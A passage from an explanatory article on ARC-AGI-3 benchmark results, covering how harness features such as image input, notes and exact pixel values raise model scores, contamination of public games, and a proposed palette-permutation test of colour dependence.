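| Official setup, screen as a grid of colour numbers | 13.33 |
| Screen as a picture instead | 47.32 |
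| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 |
| Notes that the model keeps and revises | 70.05 |
| Every past frame stored for inspection | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values of chosen pixels | 99.00 |

Replacing the grid of colour numbers with a picture more than tripled the score, although both contain the same information. But when Han and colleagues put the number grid back into the finished harness, the model performed about as well as with pictures, though it took slightly more actions and had to process far more text. The format seems to matter mainly when the model has little other help.

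Colour carries information in these games. Exact pixel values raised the score by about 5 points (last row), perhaps because they let the model distinguish similar shades or find the precise edge of an object. Training a model to disregard colour could lose some of that benefit.

With the full harness, Claude Opus 5.0 scored a perfect 100, up from 40.68 in the official setup. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reached a best score of 98.98, also without changing any model's weights. Their models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested its predictions against what had happened, and used the program to plan. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a second model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raises the total somewhat.

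All of these scores are on public games, which have been available since March 2026. Designers can therefore tune a harness to them, and newer models may have been trained on them. In tests for the ARC-AGI-3 paper, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game and left it at 0 on another.

### Recolouring a game for a pretrained model

None of these experiments changes only a game's colours, so they don't show how much a pretrained model depends on colour, though there is some reason to suspect that it does. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older puzzles, it sent the grids as bare numbers, without mentioning ARC or what the numbers stood for. The model's reasoning still used the benchmark's own colour code, referring to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the training data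 contained a lot of ARC material.

Learning the code is harmless in itself, but if the model has also learned what particular colours tend to do in ARC puzzles, those associations could fail under another palette.

Permuting the palette would be a simple way to test this. The experimenter would run the same model on a game in its original colours and then under several random permutations, using one permutation per run. A model with fixed weights can start each run afresh if the harness also clears its notes, so practice would not distort the comparison in the way it may have for the people who played recoloured Atari games. Scores vary from run to run, so each version would need several attempts.

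Under the scoring rule, even a mild dependence on colour could noticeably lower a model's score. Suppose a model has learned to treat red objects as dangerous, and the permutation has painted the goal red. The model may avoid the goal at first, then try it. If the human benchmark for the level is 20 actions and the detour raises the model's total from 20 to 25, its score for the level falls from 100 to $(20/25)^2 = 64$ per cent, even though it still finishes.

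A stable score would be harder to interpret on the public games, because a model that had memorised a solution could recognise the level by its layout and play the remembered moves whatever the colours. Running the test on the private games would largely avoid this problem.
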